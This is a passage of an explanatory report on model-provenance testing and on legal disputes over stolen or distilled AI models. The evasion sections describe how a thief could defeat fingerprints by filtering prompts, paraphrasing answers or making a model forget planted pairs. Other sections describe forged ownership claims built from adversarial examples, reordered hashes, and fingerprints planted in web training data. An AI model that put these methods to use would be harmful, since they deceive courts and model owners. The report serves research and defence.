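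The examiner adds noise to a secret image, lets the suspect model remove it, and measures the error. The examiner repeats this at 50 randomly chosen noise levels and takes the 25th percentile of the errors as the image's score. Separate networks, trained on images from outside the owner's training set, predict a threshold low enough that only one unseen image in 1,000 would reach it by chance. Every secret image that reaches its threshold is a hit. The examiner then calculates the probability of getting at least that many hits if the suspect model had never seen the images, and requires it to be below one in a million.

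In the main experiment, the owner's model was trained on 50,000 small images, 5,000 of them secret. Chance should produce about five hits among the 5,000, and 20 are enough to pass the one-in-a-million limit. The test detected 75% of training images in the owner's model, and between 74% and 80% after an attacker had fine-tuned the model or added noise to its weights. It detected none in a student model distilled using 50,000 generated images, a result that fits the definition of derivation.

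The figure of one in a million depends on the prediction about unseen images. If the true rate of chance hits were 4 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, an innocent model would also get about 20 hits and would fail the test roughly half the time. This could happen if the suspect model were good at reconstructing images of that kind. The method also requires the owner's model to reconstruct the secret images much better than public reference models do. But that comparison doesn't involve the suspect model, so it gives little protection to someone wrongly accused.

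Counting hits requires the suspect model and the secret images, but not the owner's weights. The second criterion does use the owner's weights, and the researchers fit their prediction networks separately for each owner. An examiner could in principle fit them to the suspect model instead and rely on the hits alone, so the owner would disclose several thousand images but not its weights. The conclusion would be weaker, because hits show that the suspect model trained on the secret images, and this points to stolen weights only if the images never leaked.

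### Cisco's five weight signals

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is an open-source program that compares two language models on an ordinary computer. It compares their architectures first and, if the result is inconclusive, combines five measurements of the weights into a score between 0 and 1. Three of these involve embeddings (the lists of numbers that a model stores for each token) or the size of the weights more generally.

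| Signal | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How similar selected tokens' embeddings are to one another within each model |
| Embedding norm distribution | How large the embeddings are, which partly reflects how common each token was in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights of the normalisation layers, which change little in fine-tuning |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
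| Weight-value cosine | A sample of weights from corresponding layers |

Reordering the hidden neurons inside each block can affect only the weight-value cosine. The embeddings and normalisation layers lie outside the reordered part, and the overall size of a layer does not depend on the order of its weights. The program also computes tokenizer similarity but leaves it out of the score. Cisco explains that StableLM and Pythia were trained independently but use the same tokenizer, so including it would make them look related.

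Cisco tested the program on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. It misjudged four, all related pairs with extreme changes, such as a 12-layer model distilled to four layers or a model with a completely rebuilt vocabulary. It made no errors on the unrelated pairs, but with only 56 of them, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5%. Cisco also used a benchmark of 111 pairs to set the relative importance of the program's five signals. If this was the same benchmark, the program will probably do somewhat worse on new models.

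The architecture check conflicts with Cisco's own standard. Under the program's documented rules, a close enough match in architecture counts as a "Confirmed Match", regardless of the weights. The two models that Zhu and colleagues trained from different random starts would presumably count as a match, although they are independent by Cisco's standard. Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the score from the five weight signals.

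### Who is supposed to hold both models

Anyone can run Cisco's program if both models are available to download. The program can also check a model against stored fingerprints of about 150 public base models. An owner could similarly hand over a fingerprint instead of its weights, but the recipient would need some assurance that the fingerprint came from the owner's real model.

The two research methods intended for stolen proprietary models rely on the trusted authority or court described earlier, which sees the owner's weights. In *Attesting Model Lineage*, this authority files a complaint with a judicial body to obtain the suspect model's weights. Both methods leave the dilemma unresolved because they assume a judge whom both developers trust. Their error rates help such a judge decide how far to rely on the result, but an owner must first persuade a court to order a rival to hand over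 its weights. *Attesting Model Lineage* suggests that the owner first compare the two models' answers to ordinary queries, then ask for the weights if the answers look suspicious.

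## Whether a model's answers alone can prove derivation

The owner's side of the trust paradox depends on a model's answers not being enough to prove derivation. If they were enough, the owner would not need to ask for the weights.

### Comparing answers to random prompts

Nikolic and colleagues, whose test found most of the derived models in a collection of over 600, compare only the first token of each answer. To decide whether model g derives from model f, they proceed as follows:

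1. Draw up to 3,000 short random prompts, leaving out any with a predictable continuation. Almost every model continues "To be or not to" with "be", so a match there means nothing.
2. Give the prompts to both models and calculate μ, the share of prompts on which their first tokens match.
3. Calculate the same share for g and each of several control models. These are as similar to f as possible but are certainly not ancestors of g.
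4. For each control model, test whether μ exceeds its share by more than chance would explain.
5. Conclude that g derives from f only if μ passes all these tests.

A standard correction for multiple tests keeps the overall risk of a chance success at 5%. With ten control models, for example, the smallest p-value must be below 0.005 and the largest below 0.05.

The 5% accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two medical models may give similar answers because their developers trained them on similar texts, and extra prompts make such similarities easier to detect. On the larger of two benchmarks, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77%, but precision, the share of positive results that were correct, fell from 95% to 92%.

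The choice of control models matters more. With only four controls, picked at random, precision was 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and under 10% on a more varied one. An accuser who chose unsuitable controls could make an unrelated model look derived, so someone else should choose them. But precision came close to 100% when the tester named one suspected parent in advance, as an owner accusing a rival would.

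A chatbot's first token also depends on its hidden instructions and how it phrases things. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. It keeps questions that the owner's model consistently gets wrong with high confidence and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in the same way. On 40 questions chosen this way, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave its parent's answer 39 times, and an unrelated model gave that answer 10 times. On 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones.

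Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, add a string of text to each multiple-choice question. They optimise the string until the owner's model switches from its usual answer to one it almost never gives, then check whether the suspect model makes the same switch. Across four model families, a randomly chosen derived model scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one about 98.6% of the time. Both methods use only the text of the answers. Some services also report probabilities for possible next words, which allow the finer measurements used in the three-tier proposal.

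### How often a positive result is right

When few of the tested models are derived, most of a test's positive results can be wrong even if it rarely flags unrelated models. Suppose a test detects 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. An owner runs it on 10,000 models, 100 of which derive from its own. The test flags 85 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 85 of the 184 positive results, or 46%, are correct.

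In general, if d is the share of suspects that are derived, r the share of these that the test finds, and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, the probability that a positive result is right is

rd / (rd + f(1 − d)).

The same test is right 90% of the time if d is one in ten, and 99% of the time if d is one in two. A test that is poor evidence in a search of the whole market can therefore be good evidence against a rival the owner already suspects. But the suspicion must rest on something else, such as a large unexplained download. An owner who became suspicious because the two models sounded alike would count the same resemblance twice.

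For the same reason, the precision that Nikolic and colleagues report would not hold in such a search. In their larger benchmark, 383 of the 531 models were derived. Repeating a test with fresh prompts does not solve the problem, because an unrelated model that resembles the owner's for some other reason will probably resemble it on the new prompts too. The owner needs a test that almost never identifies an unrelated model as derived.

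### Planting secret questions and answers

An owner can prepare such a test before any theft by training its model to give particular answers to secret questions. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a version in which a hash function chooses the answers. The owner writes ten questions, which can be strings of random tokens or unusual questions in ordinary English, and a list of 256 possible answers such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question qᵢ, the owner computes

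j = Hash(qᵢ, all ten questions, the whole answer list) mod 256.

The remainder j, a number from 0 to 255, gives the position of the answer in the list. Changing a word in any question changes the hashes for all ten. The owner then fine-tunes the model until it reliably gives the assigned answers. The training also includes many system prompts (instructions that a service puts before the user's question), because a thief may use one that tells the model to talk like a pirate or to begin every reply with "ANSWER:".

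To check a suspect model, the owner asks the ten questions and counts the assigned answers. Two are enough. Russinovich and colleagues found that models without the fingerprint gave an assigned answer less than once in 1,000 times. At that rate, the probability of two or more matches in ten is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 4.5 in 100,000. With this error rate in place of 1%, a positive result in the search of 10,000 models would be right more than 99% of the time.

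The fingerprint survived fine-tuning in the experiments, but some fine-tuned models needed several rounds of questions before they gave two assigned answers. Most needed a few rounds, some needed 25 or 35, and one needed 270. The 4.5 in 100,000 figure applies to a single round. If every round gave an unrelated model a new 1 in 1,000 chance on each question, its chance of passing within 35 rounds would be about 4%. A court should therefore ask how many rounds the owner ran.

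### Finding odd answers that a model already gives

An owner who planted no fingerprint in a model can look for a natural one, such as a nonsense prompt to which the model already gives a stable answer. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such prompts. Its program starts a prompt with random tokens, continues it with tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and records the model's answer. It then replaces tokens in the prompt, step by step, to make that answer more probable. It does this with several system prompts, on both the original model and fine-tuned versions, so that the finished prompt is more likely to work on a thief's version.

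Such answers should last because fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles text like its new training data, and that data contains almost no nonsense of this kind. Tsai and colleagues derive a limit on how far one training step can shift the log-probability of the secret answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shift is at most about

ηL²(ρ + (1 − ρ)√(2 ln(2/δ) / n)),

where η is the step size, L the largest possible gradient, ρ the share of rare prompts in the new data, and n the number of examples in the step. The limit is low when rare prompts are scarce and the step uses many examples. But fine-tuning takes many steps, and the derivation assumes that ordinary examples push the secret answer up about as often as down. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula.

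Tsai and colleagues made ten fingerprints for each of four models with 7 to 13 billion weights. After they fine-tuned the models on five datasets, 93–100% of the fingerprints still worked. The results varied more across nine descendants of Llama 2 that other developers had published. A Japanese version gave all ten secret answers, but the medical model Meditron gave only two.

None of the fingerprints worked on five unrelated models. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 45%. Tsai and colleagues also calculate that a random nine-token answer would match about twice in 10³⁰ attempts. This assumes that models answer nonsense at random, which they may not. Even so, two exact matches of that length would be hard to explain by coincidence.

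### Secret questions are used up

A statistical comparison doesn't depend on secret prompts, because a judge can draw new random ones for every dispute. Secret questions, like the fake entries that companies plant in databases, become much less useful once the owner reveals them in a dispute, because the thief can then block them or train the model to answer differently. Sealing the court file would not fully prevent this, because the judge's queries go to the accused's servers, where the accused could read them.

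In Chain & Hash, each hash covers all ten questions and the full answer list, so nobody can check one answer without seeing the whole set. Tsai and colleagues instead have the owner publish hashes of its fingerprints before releasing the model, then test the suspect model privately. The owner reveals a fingerprint only when it needs to prove ownership, and can save the others for later disputes.

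The owner therefore has to disclose something after all, but only a few lines of text that are useless for running the model. It can prepare spare questions in advance, and it needs enough of them to last as long as the model is worth stealing.

### The accused controls the interface

The methods of Nikolic, Zhang, Wu and their colleagues all assume that the accused does not change the model or its service to defeat the test. A thief who expects a test can do this in several ways, because every question and answer passes through the thief's own software.

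Nonsense prompts are easy to filter out by their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Tsai and colleagues set a filter to reject any prompt with a higher perplexity than 95% of ordinary prompts, and it rejected all their fingerprints. When they changed the search to favour more natural text, the filter rejected only 20% of the fingerprints, but the share that worked after fine-tuning fell from 100% to 80%.

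The accused can also paraphrase the questions a model receives or the answers it gives. When Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase every question, their fingerprint's success rate fell from 99% to 79%. Paraphrasing every answer cut it to two in ten, exactly the number needed to prove derivation. This defence is expensive because the thief must apply it to every customer's query, and a thief with such a good paraphrasing model might use that instead of the stolen one. Russinovich and colleagues concede that a model forced to give the same output every time would escape detection, but no customer would use it.

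Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, design a fingerprint for a thief who has the weights, runs the service and can alter any answer. Their thief can also learn a secret question and answer in one lawsuit and pass them to another thief, who trains the model to forget them. The scheme works as follows:

1. A registration authority draws a secret key and uses it to set up an encoder, a small network that turns sentences into gibberish.
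2. The owner fine-tunes its model to turn the gibberish back into the original sentences.
3. In a dispute, the judge encodes a sentence that no earlier case has used and sends the result to the suspect service.
4. The judge measures how similar the answer is to the original sentence.

The thief cannot find the encoder in the stolen weights because it was never part of them. Making the model forget one pair does not remove its general ability to decode. Small changes to the answer don't hide the fingerprint, because the judge accepts inexact matches and the model adds an error-correcting code. This code consists of extra symbols that help restore altered or missing ones. Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 12 models against more than ten attacks, some of which reduced the success rate of older planted fingerprints to zero.

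The encoder in the main experiments has only two linear layers. In principle, anyone with enough pairs of inputs and outputs can work out a linear function, so the protection may weaken as disputes accumulate. A filter might also catch the gibberish. The scheme also needs an authority and a judge whom both developers trust, although the authority and judge handle only the encoder and the test sentences and never see either model's weights.

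A negative result is still unreliable. Zhang et al. and Wu et al. both count an unreadable answer as a mismatch, so a service that refuses suspicious questions looks less likely to derive from the stolen weights than one that answers them.

### How an accuser can manufacture evidence

The accuser may be the dishonest party. Xiong and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a model can extract natural fingerprints from it and then claim to own it. An accuser could exploit a statistical comparison in a similar way, because μ is the same whichever model came first. The accuser could train its own model on the suspect model's answers until the two resembled each other, then present its model as the parent.

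Chain & Hash is meant to prevent forgery by using a hash to assign the answers. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that the chance of guessing all ten is at most one in 256¹⁰, but the test requires only two matches. An accuser could collect ten questions that the suspect model already answers with phrases on the list, then reorder the list and recompute the hashes until two assigned answers matched the model's. This would require no training and about 1,500 attempts on average, which an ordinary computer could make in seconds.

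*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that an accuser can prepare false evidence even before the suspect model exists. The paper studies image classifiers. To prove ownership of one, the owner typically presents images with unusual labels, and the judge concludes that the suspect model is stolen if it gives enough of the same labels.

Their attack uses adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees little difference but a classifier gives the wrong label. An altered image that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task. The accuser trains a model on data similar to the future suspect's, along with a few independent models, and alters 100 images until they fool all of these models in the desired way. The accuser then publishes a timestamped commitment to its model and the images. When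 a competitor later releases an honestly trained classifier, it makes many of the same mistakes and so appears to be stolen.

Liu and colleagues tested false claims against four watermarks (Adi, EWE, Li and DAWN) and two fingerprints (Lukas and Dataset Inference). The success of these claims depended on how many matching labels the judge required. With a threshold halfway between the typical scores of independent models and those of copies, the claims succeeded against all six schemes on every dataset. With a stricter threshold based only on the copies' scores, they failed against Li on two of the three datasets and against DAWN in one set-up.

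The accuser also succeeded against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service, without knowing its architecture or training data. Rekognition gave the accuser's wrong label for about 68% of the images, enough to pass even the stricter threshold for the five schemes that count matching labels. This experiment had only two possible labels, so accidental agreement was much more likely than with a nine-token answer.

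These results do not show how often such an attack would work on language models. But Wu and colleagues found that when they optimised their added text very strongly, it also began to steer independently trained language models. An accuser could exploit this by optimising the text to steer models in general as strongly as possible.

Liu and colleagues propose several countermeasures. A judge can train independent models and reject the claim if the accuser's images make these look stolen too. For language models, the judge could use unrelated published models instead, and Tsai and colleagues include such a check. The judge could also create the test images itself, much as the authority in iSeal chooses the sentences. The accused can train its model to resist altered images. In one experiment this cut the agreement from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%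 and multiplied the computation needed for training several times. For fingerprints, an accuser could in principle prove that it had followed the prescribed procedure, but the proof would have to cover the model's training, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

### What a timestamped commitment can prevent

If an accuser publishes a commitment to its secret questions and answers before the suspect model exists, it cannot have copied them from that model or reordered the answers until the model passed. If the commitment also covers the accuser's weights, the accuser cannot have trained them later to imitate the suspect model. If a thief adds its own fingerprint to a stolen model, the thief's commitment will have a later date than the real owner's.

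*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats dated commitments as the standard way to settle competing claims. The owner lodges a commitment to its fingerprints with a trusted third party before releasing the model, and the earlier date takes priority. Russinovich and colleagues instead require the rightful owner to show its fingerprint on the earliest public version of the model. Their rule does not help an owner who has never published its weights or offered the model as a service.

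Timestamps also make the judge's other checks more useful. Without them, an accuser can query the suspect model and craft examples that fool only that model. Testing those examples on independent models would then reveal nothing wrong.

A timestamped commitment does not show that the evidence can distinguish a stolen model from an unrelated one. The attack by Liu and colleagues succeeds despite such a commitment because the altered images work on models that nobody has trained yet.

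Tsai and colleagues describe another attack that gives a false claimant an earlier timestamp than the honest owner. The attacker invents a nonsense prompt and answer, commits to them, and posts many copies on public websites. A developer collects the pages as training data, and its model learns the answer. When the developer releases the model, the attacker reveals the older commitment and claims ownership. In a simulation, longer fingerprints required more poisoned examples, but the number remained fairly low even for a 54-token fingerprint. Tsai and colleagues recommend using long fingerprints and thoroughly removing duplicates from training data.

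An accuser could also publish thousands of commitments and open only one that happened to match. If each had a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of matching, 20,000 of them would give the accuser a roughly 60% chance of at least one match. A judge would need to know how many commitments the accuser had made, as well as the date of the one it opened.

Finally, an owner who made no commitment before the dispute cannot remedy that afterwards. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp.

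### When the weights are still necessary

A model's answers can be enough to show derivation if the owner can query the suspect model. Suppose the owner committed to a small set of long secret answers before the suspect model existed, unrelated models do not give those answers, and the suspect model gives several of them. Derivation is then by far the most likely explanation, and the owner has not shown anyone its weights. Distillation is less likely because a rival who buys answers to ordinary questions would probably never ask the questions that produce the secret answers. Account logs are better evidence of distillation.

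Comparing ordinary answers gives weaker evidence, but anyone who can query both models can repeat the comparison. If both developers sell access, an outsider could run the test by Nikolic and colleagues without permission from either. But Nikolic and colleagues used small models, and researchers tried the planted and natural fingerprints described here on models of up to 13 billion weights, so error rates could be quite different for the largest commercial models. A close resemblance would justify an investigation, and perhaps a court order for a white-box test, but by itself it should not decide the case.

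The premise holds fully when the owner cannot query the suspect model, for instance because the accused uses it only internally. It largely holds when the owner prepared nothing in advance or the accused disguises the model's answers well. Black-box tests do little to help an innocent developer in any of these situations, because a thief who filters the right questions can produce the same negative result.

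## Confidential disclosure to courts, and accusations whose evidence stays secret

An owner could show its weights only to a judge or to an expert who is legally bound to keep them secret. This is the natural objection to the owner's side of the trust paradox, which assumes that inspection endangers the secret. A Chinese lawsuit over a photo filter shows how a court can compare two companies' models, and how much depends on the records the accused can produce.

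### Douyin v. Yiruike

On 15 June 2020, the Chinese video app Douyin added an effect that redraws a user's face in the style of a Japanese comic. Fifty days later, Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its camera app, B612. Douyin sued, and on 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled in its favour on appeal. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the case is believed to be the first of its kind in China.

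Douyin had spent heavily on its model. According to Zhong Lun (2025), a Chinese law firm, it hired artists to draw comic versions of more than 50,000 photographs of faces. Its engineers then adapted CycleGAN, an existing model that converts images from one style to another, and trained it on the pairs of photographs and drawings. When adjusting the model could not fix its mistakes, the artists corrected the drawings by hand.

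The evidence included a comparison of the pictures the two apps made from the same photographs. The results were similar, while comic filters from other companies produced clearly different ones. Like control models in a black-box test, these other filters showed that the task itself didn't force every developer to produce similar pictures.

Technical experts also compared the models themselves. *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Beijing authorities (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), reports that the two models were nearly the same in structure, resolution, activation functions (the simple operations between layers) and the data in their convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image. The pictures had similar flaws too.

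Two models developed separately from CycleGAN will have something in common, so the experts had to rule out this shared starting point as the explanation for the similarities. According to Zhong Lun, they found that Douyin's model clearly differed from other models of its general type, while Yiruike's differed from Douyin's only in details that hardly affected the pictures. They thought it unlikely that both companies had arrived at such similar designs independently.

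An expert also told the court that a technician could extract and decrypt the model. If so, Yiruike could have obtained it without breaking into Douyin's servers, and Douyin may have obtained Yiruike's model the same way. Neither Zhong Lun nor the casebook specifies how the experts got either model.

### The burden of proof and the remedy

The court did not require direct evidence of copying. A summary by China's Supreme People's Court, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), lists three considerations: whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model, how similar the models were, and whether Yiruike had developed its own independently. Together these made it "highly probable" that Yiruike had used Douyin's structure and parameters directly.

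Yiruike replied that an outside developer had made its effect independently. The judge explained that Yiruike had to prove this. The Beijing casebook reports that Yiruike never produced valid evidence of how anyone had designed or trained the model or tuned its parameters, and the court counted the lack of evidence against it.

The owner therefore had to prove access and close similarity, and the accused then had to explain where its model came from. An innocent developer would struggle to do this if it had lost its records or bought the model from a contractor who kept none. A developer with good records can answer the charge only by disclosing them, at least to the court. The judgment thus makes it easier for an owner to prove theft without disclosing its weights, partly by putting more pressure on the accused to disclose its own records.

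Douyin had asked for more than 5 million yuan and an order to stop the infringement and undo its effects. The trial court awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, about $220,000 in total, and dismissed its other claims. The appeal court upheld the ruling. An award of that size would hardly deter someone from stealing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

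The case is also an easier test than a dispute over a large language model. The two models were so alike that the experts did not have to trace one through heavy fine-tuning or reordered neurons. Douyin had already distributed its effect to millions of phones. If anyone with the right skills could extract the model from a phone, letting an expert examine it added little risk, whereas an owner whose weights have never left its servers would risk much more.

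### Which law protects the weights

The court applied Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on fair dealing between businesses. It found that Douyin had invested heavily in its model and gained a competitive advantage from it. Yiruike had avoided that expense, and users could easily switch between the two companies' effects. In the court's view, companies that develop AI models accept as a matter of business ethics that nobody may use another company's trained structure and parameters without permission.

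The copyright claim concerned the comic pictures, not the weights, so the courts did not decide whether copyright can protect weights. Commentators often summarise the judgment as protecting models under competition law but not copyright, which is accurate only as a description of the outcome. The trial court decided that the pictures were not copyright works because the effect converted each face in a largely fixed way, with no room for personal expression. Neither side appealed on this point. Zhong Lun suggests that a model's structure might qualify for copyright by analogy with software, while its parameters have a weaker claim.

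Zhong Lun thinks Douyin was wise not to rely on trade-secret law, even though the file was secret. Douyin had no evidence that Yiruike had bribed an employee or broken into a computer, so the most likely explanation was that someone had taken apart the publicly available app. Chinese trade-secret law generally accepts such reverse engineering as a defence. So do the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, although a contract may forbid reverse engineering.

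Someone who copies weights from a private server has no such defence. The American statute lists theft, bribery, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage among the improper means of acquiring a secret. Trade-secret law therefore suits the central case of the trust paradox better than it suited Douyin's case, provided the owner can show how the weights got out. In *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, an article for the law firm Han Kun, 吴 and 郑 (2026) describe trade secrecy as an increasingly important protection for AI, partly because it requires no publication. They add that its limits are unclear because an AI system combines many elements.

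Evidence of improper acquisition can come from outside both models. In a dispute over software for designing industrial compressors, also summarised by China IP Law Update, the owners used evidence from the police and market regulators, and the rival's earlier admission that it had taken their secrets. They also studied eight documents supplied with the rival's products. The product codes followed the owners' naming system, and the performance data the owners could work out from the documents matched their own. The rival could not explain the match, and the Supreme People's Court awarded about 166 million yuan, more than a hundred times as much as Douyin received.

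### How courts limit disclosure

Courts have long handled evidence that one competitor must not show another. In the United States, Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to issue a protective order requiring that a trade secret "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way". Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court may not direct disclosure of an alleged trade secret before its owner has had a chance to explain, in a sealed filing, why it should stay confidential.

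Many protective orders sort evidence into levels. At a common upper level, "attorneys' eyes only", a party's outside lawyers and approved experts may see the material, but its engineers and managers may not. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order with a stricter level for source code:

1. The party that owns the code puts it on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a locked room.
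2. The other side's lawyers and experts read it there. They may not copy it to any device.
3. They may request paper copies of limited portions that they need for the case.
4. Before an expert gets access, the other side learns who the expert is and whom the expert has worked for, and can object.
5. The expert signs an agreement to obey the order and accepts that the court can punish a violation.

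A similar procedure could work for weights with a few changes. Paper extracts are useless for comparing billions of numbers, and running a large model takes a powerful computer. The two sides could either put both files on one machine or keep them in separate rooms and let the expert carry only measurements between them. With the neuron-matching test of Zhu and colleagues, for example, the expert could record how each model's neurons respond to the same texts and leave the weights behind.

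In the European Union, Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive forbids parties, lawyers, witnesses, experts and court staff from using or disclosing a secret that the court has identified as confidential. This duty continues after the case ends, unless the information becomes generally known or the court finds that it wasn't a trade secret. Courts must also be able to restrict access to documents and hearings, and to publish a version of the judgment with the secret passages removed.

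To ensure a fair trial, the European directive requires the group with access to include at least one person from each party as well as the parties' lawyers. An American court can often exclude a rival's employees altogether. This difference matters more for training records than for weights, because the rival's representative could remember the methods described in the records but could attend an examination of the weights without receiving a copy.

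The public usually learns the result without seeing the secret. The Beijing court's decision, for example, is available in redacted form. But judges in many countries must also let the public see how they reach their decisions. The US appeals court for California and other western states generally requires "compelling reasons" before a judge may seal evidence attached to a motion that could decide the case. Trade secrets can meet this standard, but the owner must argue for sealing and may not get everything sealed.

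### What the owner must still specify

Even under a confidentiality order, the owner must explain what its secret is. California's trade-secret statute requires the owner to identify the secret "with reasonable particularity" before demanding evidence about it from the accused. The rule prevents an accuser from searching a rival's files and then claiming whatever it finds. In 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states held in *Quintara v. Ruifeng* that the federal trade-secret act has no such requirement at the start of a case. But to win, the owner must still identify the secret with sufficient precision.

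Weights are easier than most secrets to identify without disclosure. A company that accuses a former engineer of taking "our training methods" has to describe those methods. An owner of weights can identify the exact file by its hash, and an earlier commitment can show that the file existed before the dispute.

The accused may object that the owner's model consists mostly of public ingredients, such as a published architecture and text from the web. The Supreme People's Court considered a similar argument in a case about purifying a protein from human blood cells, which China IP Law Update also summarises. The general technique was well known, but the owner had developed a particular sequence of steps, ingredients and settings through repeated experiments. The court held that the complete process could still be secret, and that the accused could not disprove this by collecting fragments from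 different publications. The same reasoning would suit weights, because nobody could reconstruct them from the published ingredients alone.

Besides showing that the models are similar, the owner must usually prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret and that the accused obtained or used them improperly. The evidence may include access logs, security rules and the names of employees who could access the weights. This information would also be useful to a thief, so disclosing it to prove the case may put the owner's security at risk.

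### Leaks, conflicted experts and absent defendants

Confidentiality orders can fail through carelessness. In a patent dispute between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's lawyers received confidential terms of Apple's licence agreements. They left some of these terms visible in an expert's report and posted it where Samsung employees could read it. In 2014 a judge ordered the law firm to pay Apple and Nokia about $2 million in costs and fees, but this could not undo the disclosure.

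Courts are also targets for hackers. After attackers compromised widely used SolarWinds software, the US federal courts announced in January 2021 that they would accept highly sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device, and store them on computers not connected to their network. Even with such precautions, a court that held the weights of several leading models would be a tempting target. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping the weights in its own lawyers' offices and giving the court only the expert's results.

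Inspection on the other side's machine creates a different risk, that the examiner's results will be lost. In November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI over its training data, told a court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results that the newspaper's experts had saved on a computer provided for the inspection. The lawyers did not believe the erasure was deliberate. An examiner in a theft case would need to save results where the accused could not change or delete them.

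Suitable experts are hard to find because someone who understands the largest models well enough to examine them has probably worked for a company that builds them, or hopes to. The Northern District of California's model protective order bars anyone who has worked for a party or its competitors, or expects to, from serving as an outside expert. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude many of the best-qualified people. An academic without such ties could run an established white-box test, but might find it harder to notice that a thief had disguised a model in a new way.

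The accused may also refuse to hand over its model. An American judge can penalise a party that disobeys an order to produce evidence, for example by treating the disputed fact as proved or by entering judgment against it. These penalties work poorly against a company that has no offices or customers in the United States and ignores the lawsuit. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give a foreign court data stored in China without official approval, so even a willing defendant might be unable to comply.

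A judgment against an absent defendant gives outsiders little evidence that one model derives from the other, because the court may never have compared them. The owner could sue in the defendant's country if it trusted the courts there with its own weights. If the defendant has published its weights, an expert in the owner's country can run a white-box test without the defendant's cooperation, but the owner still can't get the defendant's training records.

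Inspection therefore endangers the secret less than the trust paradox suggests when both companies are subject to the same capable court. A locked room and an offline machine make weights hard to copy, and the penalties for copying them are severe. The danger is much greater when the companies are in rival countries, since each may reject the other's courts.

### Accusing without showing the evidence

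An accuser can avoid these risks by making the accusation public and keeping the evidence secret. Several did so in 2026, though they alleged distillation rather than theft of weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

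Anthropic explained in general terms how it had identified the companies. It compared internet addresses, examined request metadata and looked for shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Anthropic also described the kinds of questions each developer had asked, but it did not publish the accounts, the addresses or the logs of the exchanges.

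The US government then made its own accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot in July. In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the FBI joined in.

How much official support strengthens the accusations depends on where the officials got their evidence. An intelligence agency might have intercepted messages or found a witness, which would be independent of anything in a company's logs. But if the officials relied on what the American developers had told them, all the accusations could rest on the same few sets of logs. An outsider who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether the accusations are independent of one another.

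Anthropic has understandable reasons to keep the logs secret. Publishing them would show distillers which patterns revealed them, and they could then avoid those patterns. It could also expose innocent customers whose accounts looked suspicious. Publishing secret fingerprint questions would likewise help people evade detection.

The full logs could show that someone connected with a company had asked Claude millions of questions, but not what that person did with the answers. Developers also query rival models to compare them with their own, and resellers send many customers' questions through one account. The number and type of questions can make these innocent explanations unlikely. But to prove that the company trained on the answers, an investigator would normally need its training data, which only the company has.

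Outsiders cannot settle the matter by examining the models either. The accused companies have published many of their models' weights, but a white-box test looks for descent from another model's weights, which distillation does not involve. A model might also imitate Claude's style, or even call itself Claude, because its developer trained it on web pages where other people had posted Claude's answers.

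Critics of Anthropic's charge also accuse the company of hypocrisy, because it had trained its own models on books without the authors' permission. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. This may affect how much sympathy the company deserves, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts existed or who ran them.

The other objection is that the numbers do not show how much the accused gained. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it used about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason like its own R1 model. The 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's accusation are less than a fifth of that, while the 13 million attributed to MiniMax are about 16 times as many. So even if every figure is correct, distillation could have mattered a great deal to one of the accused and very little to another.

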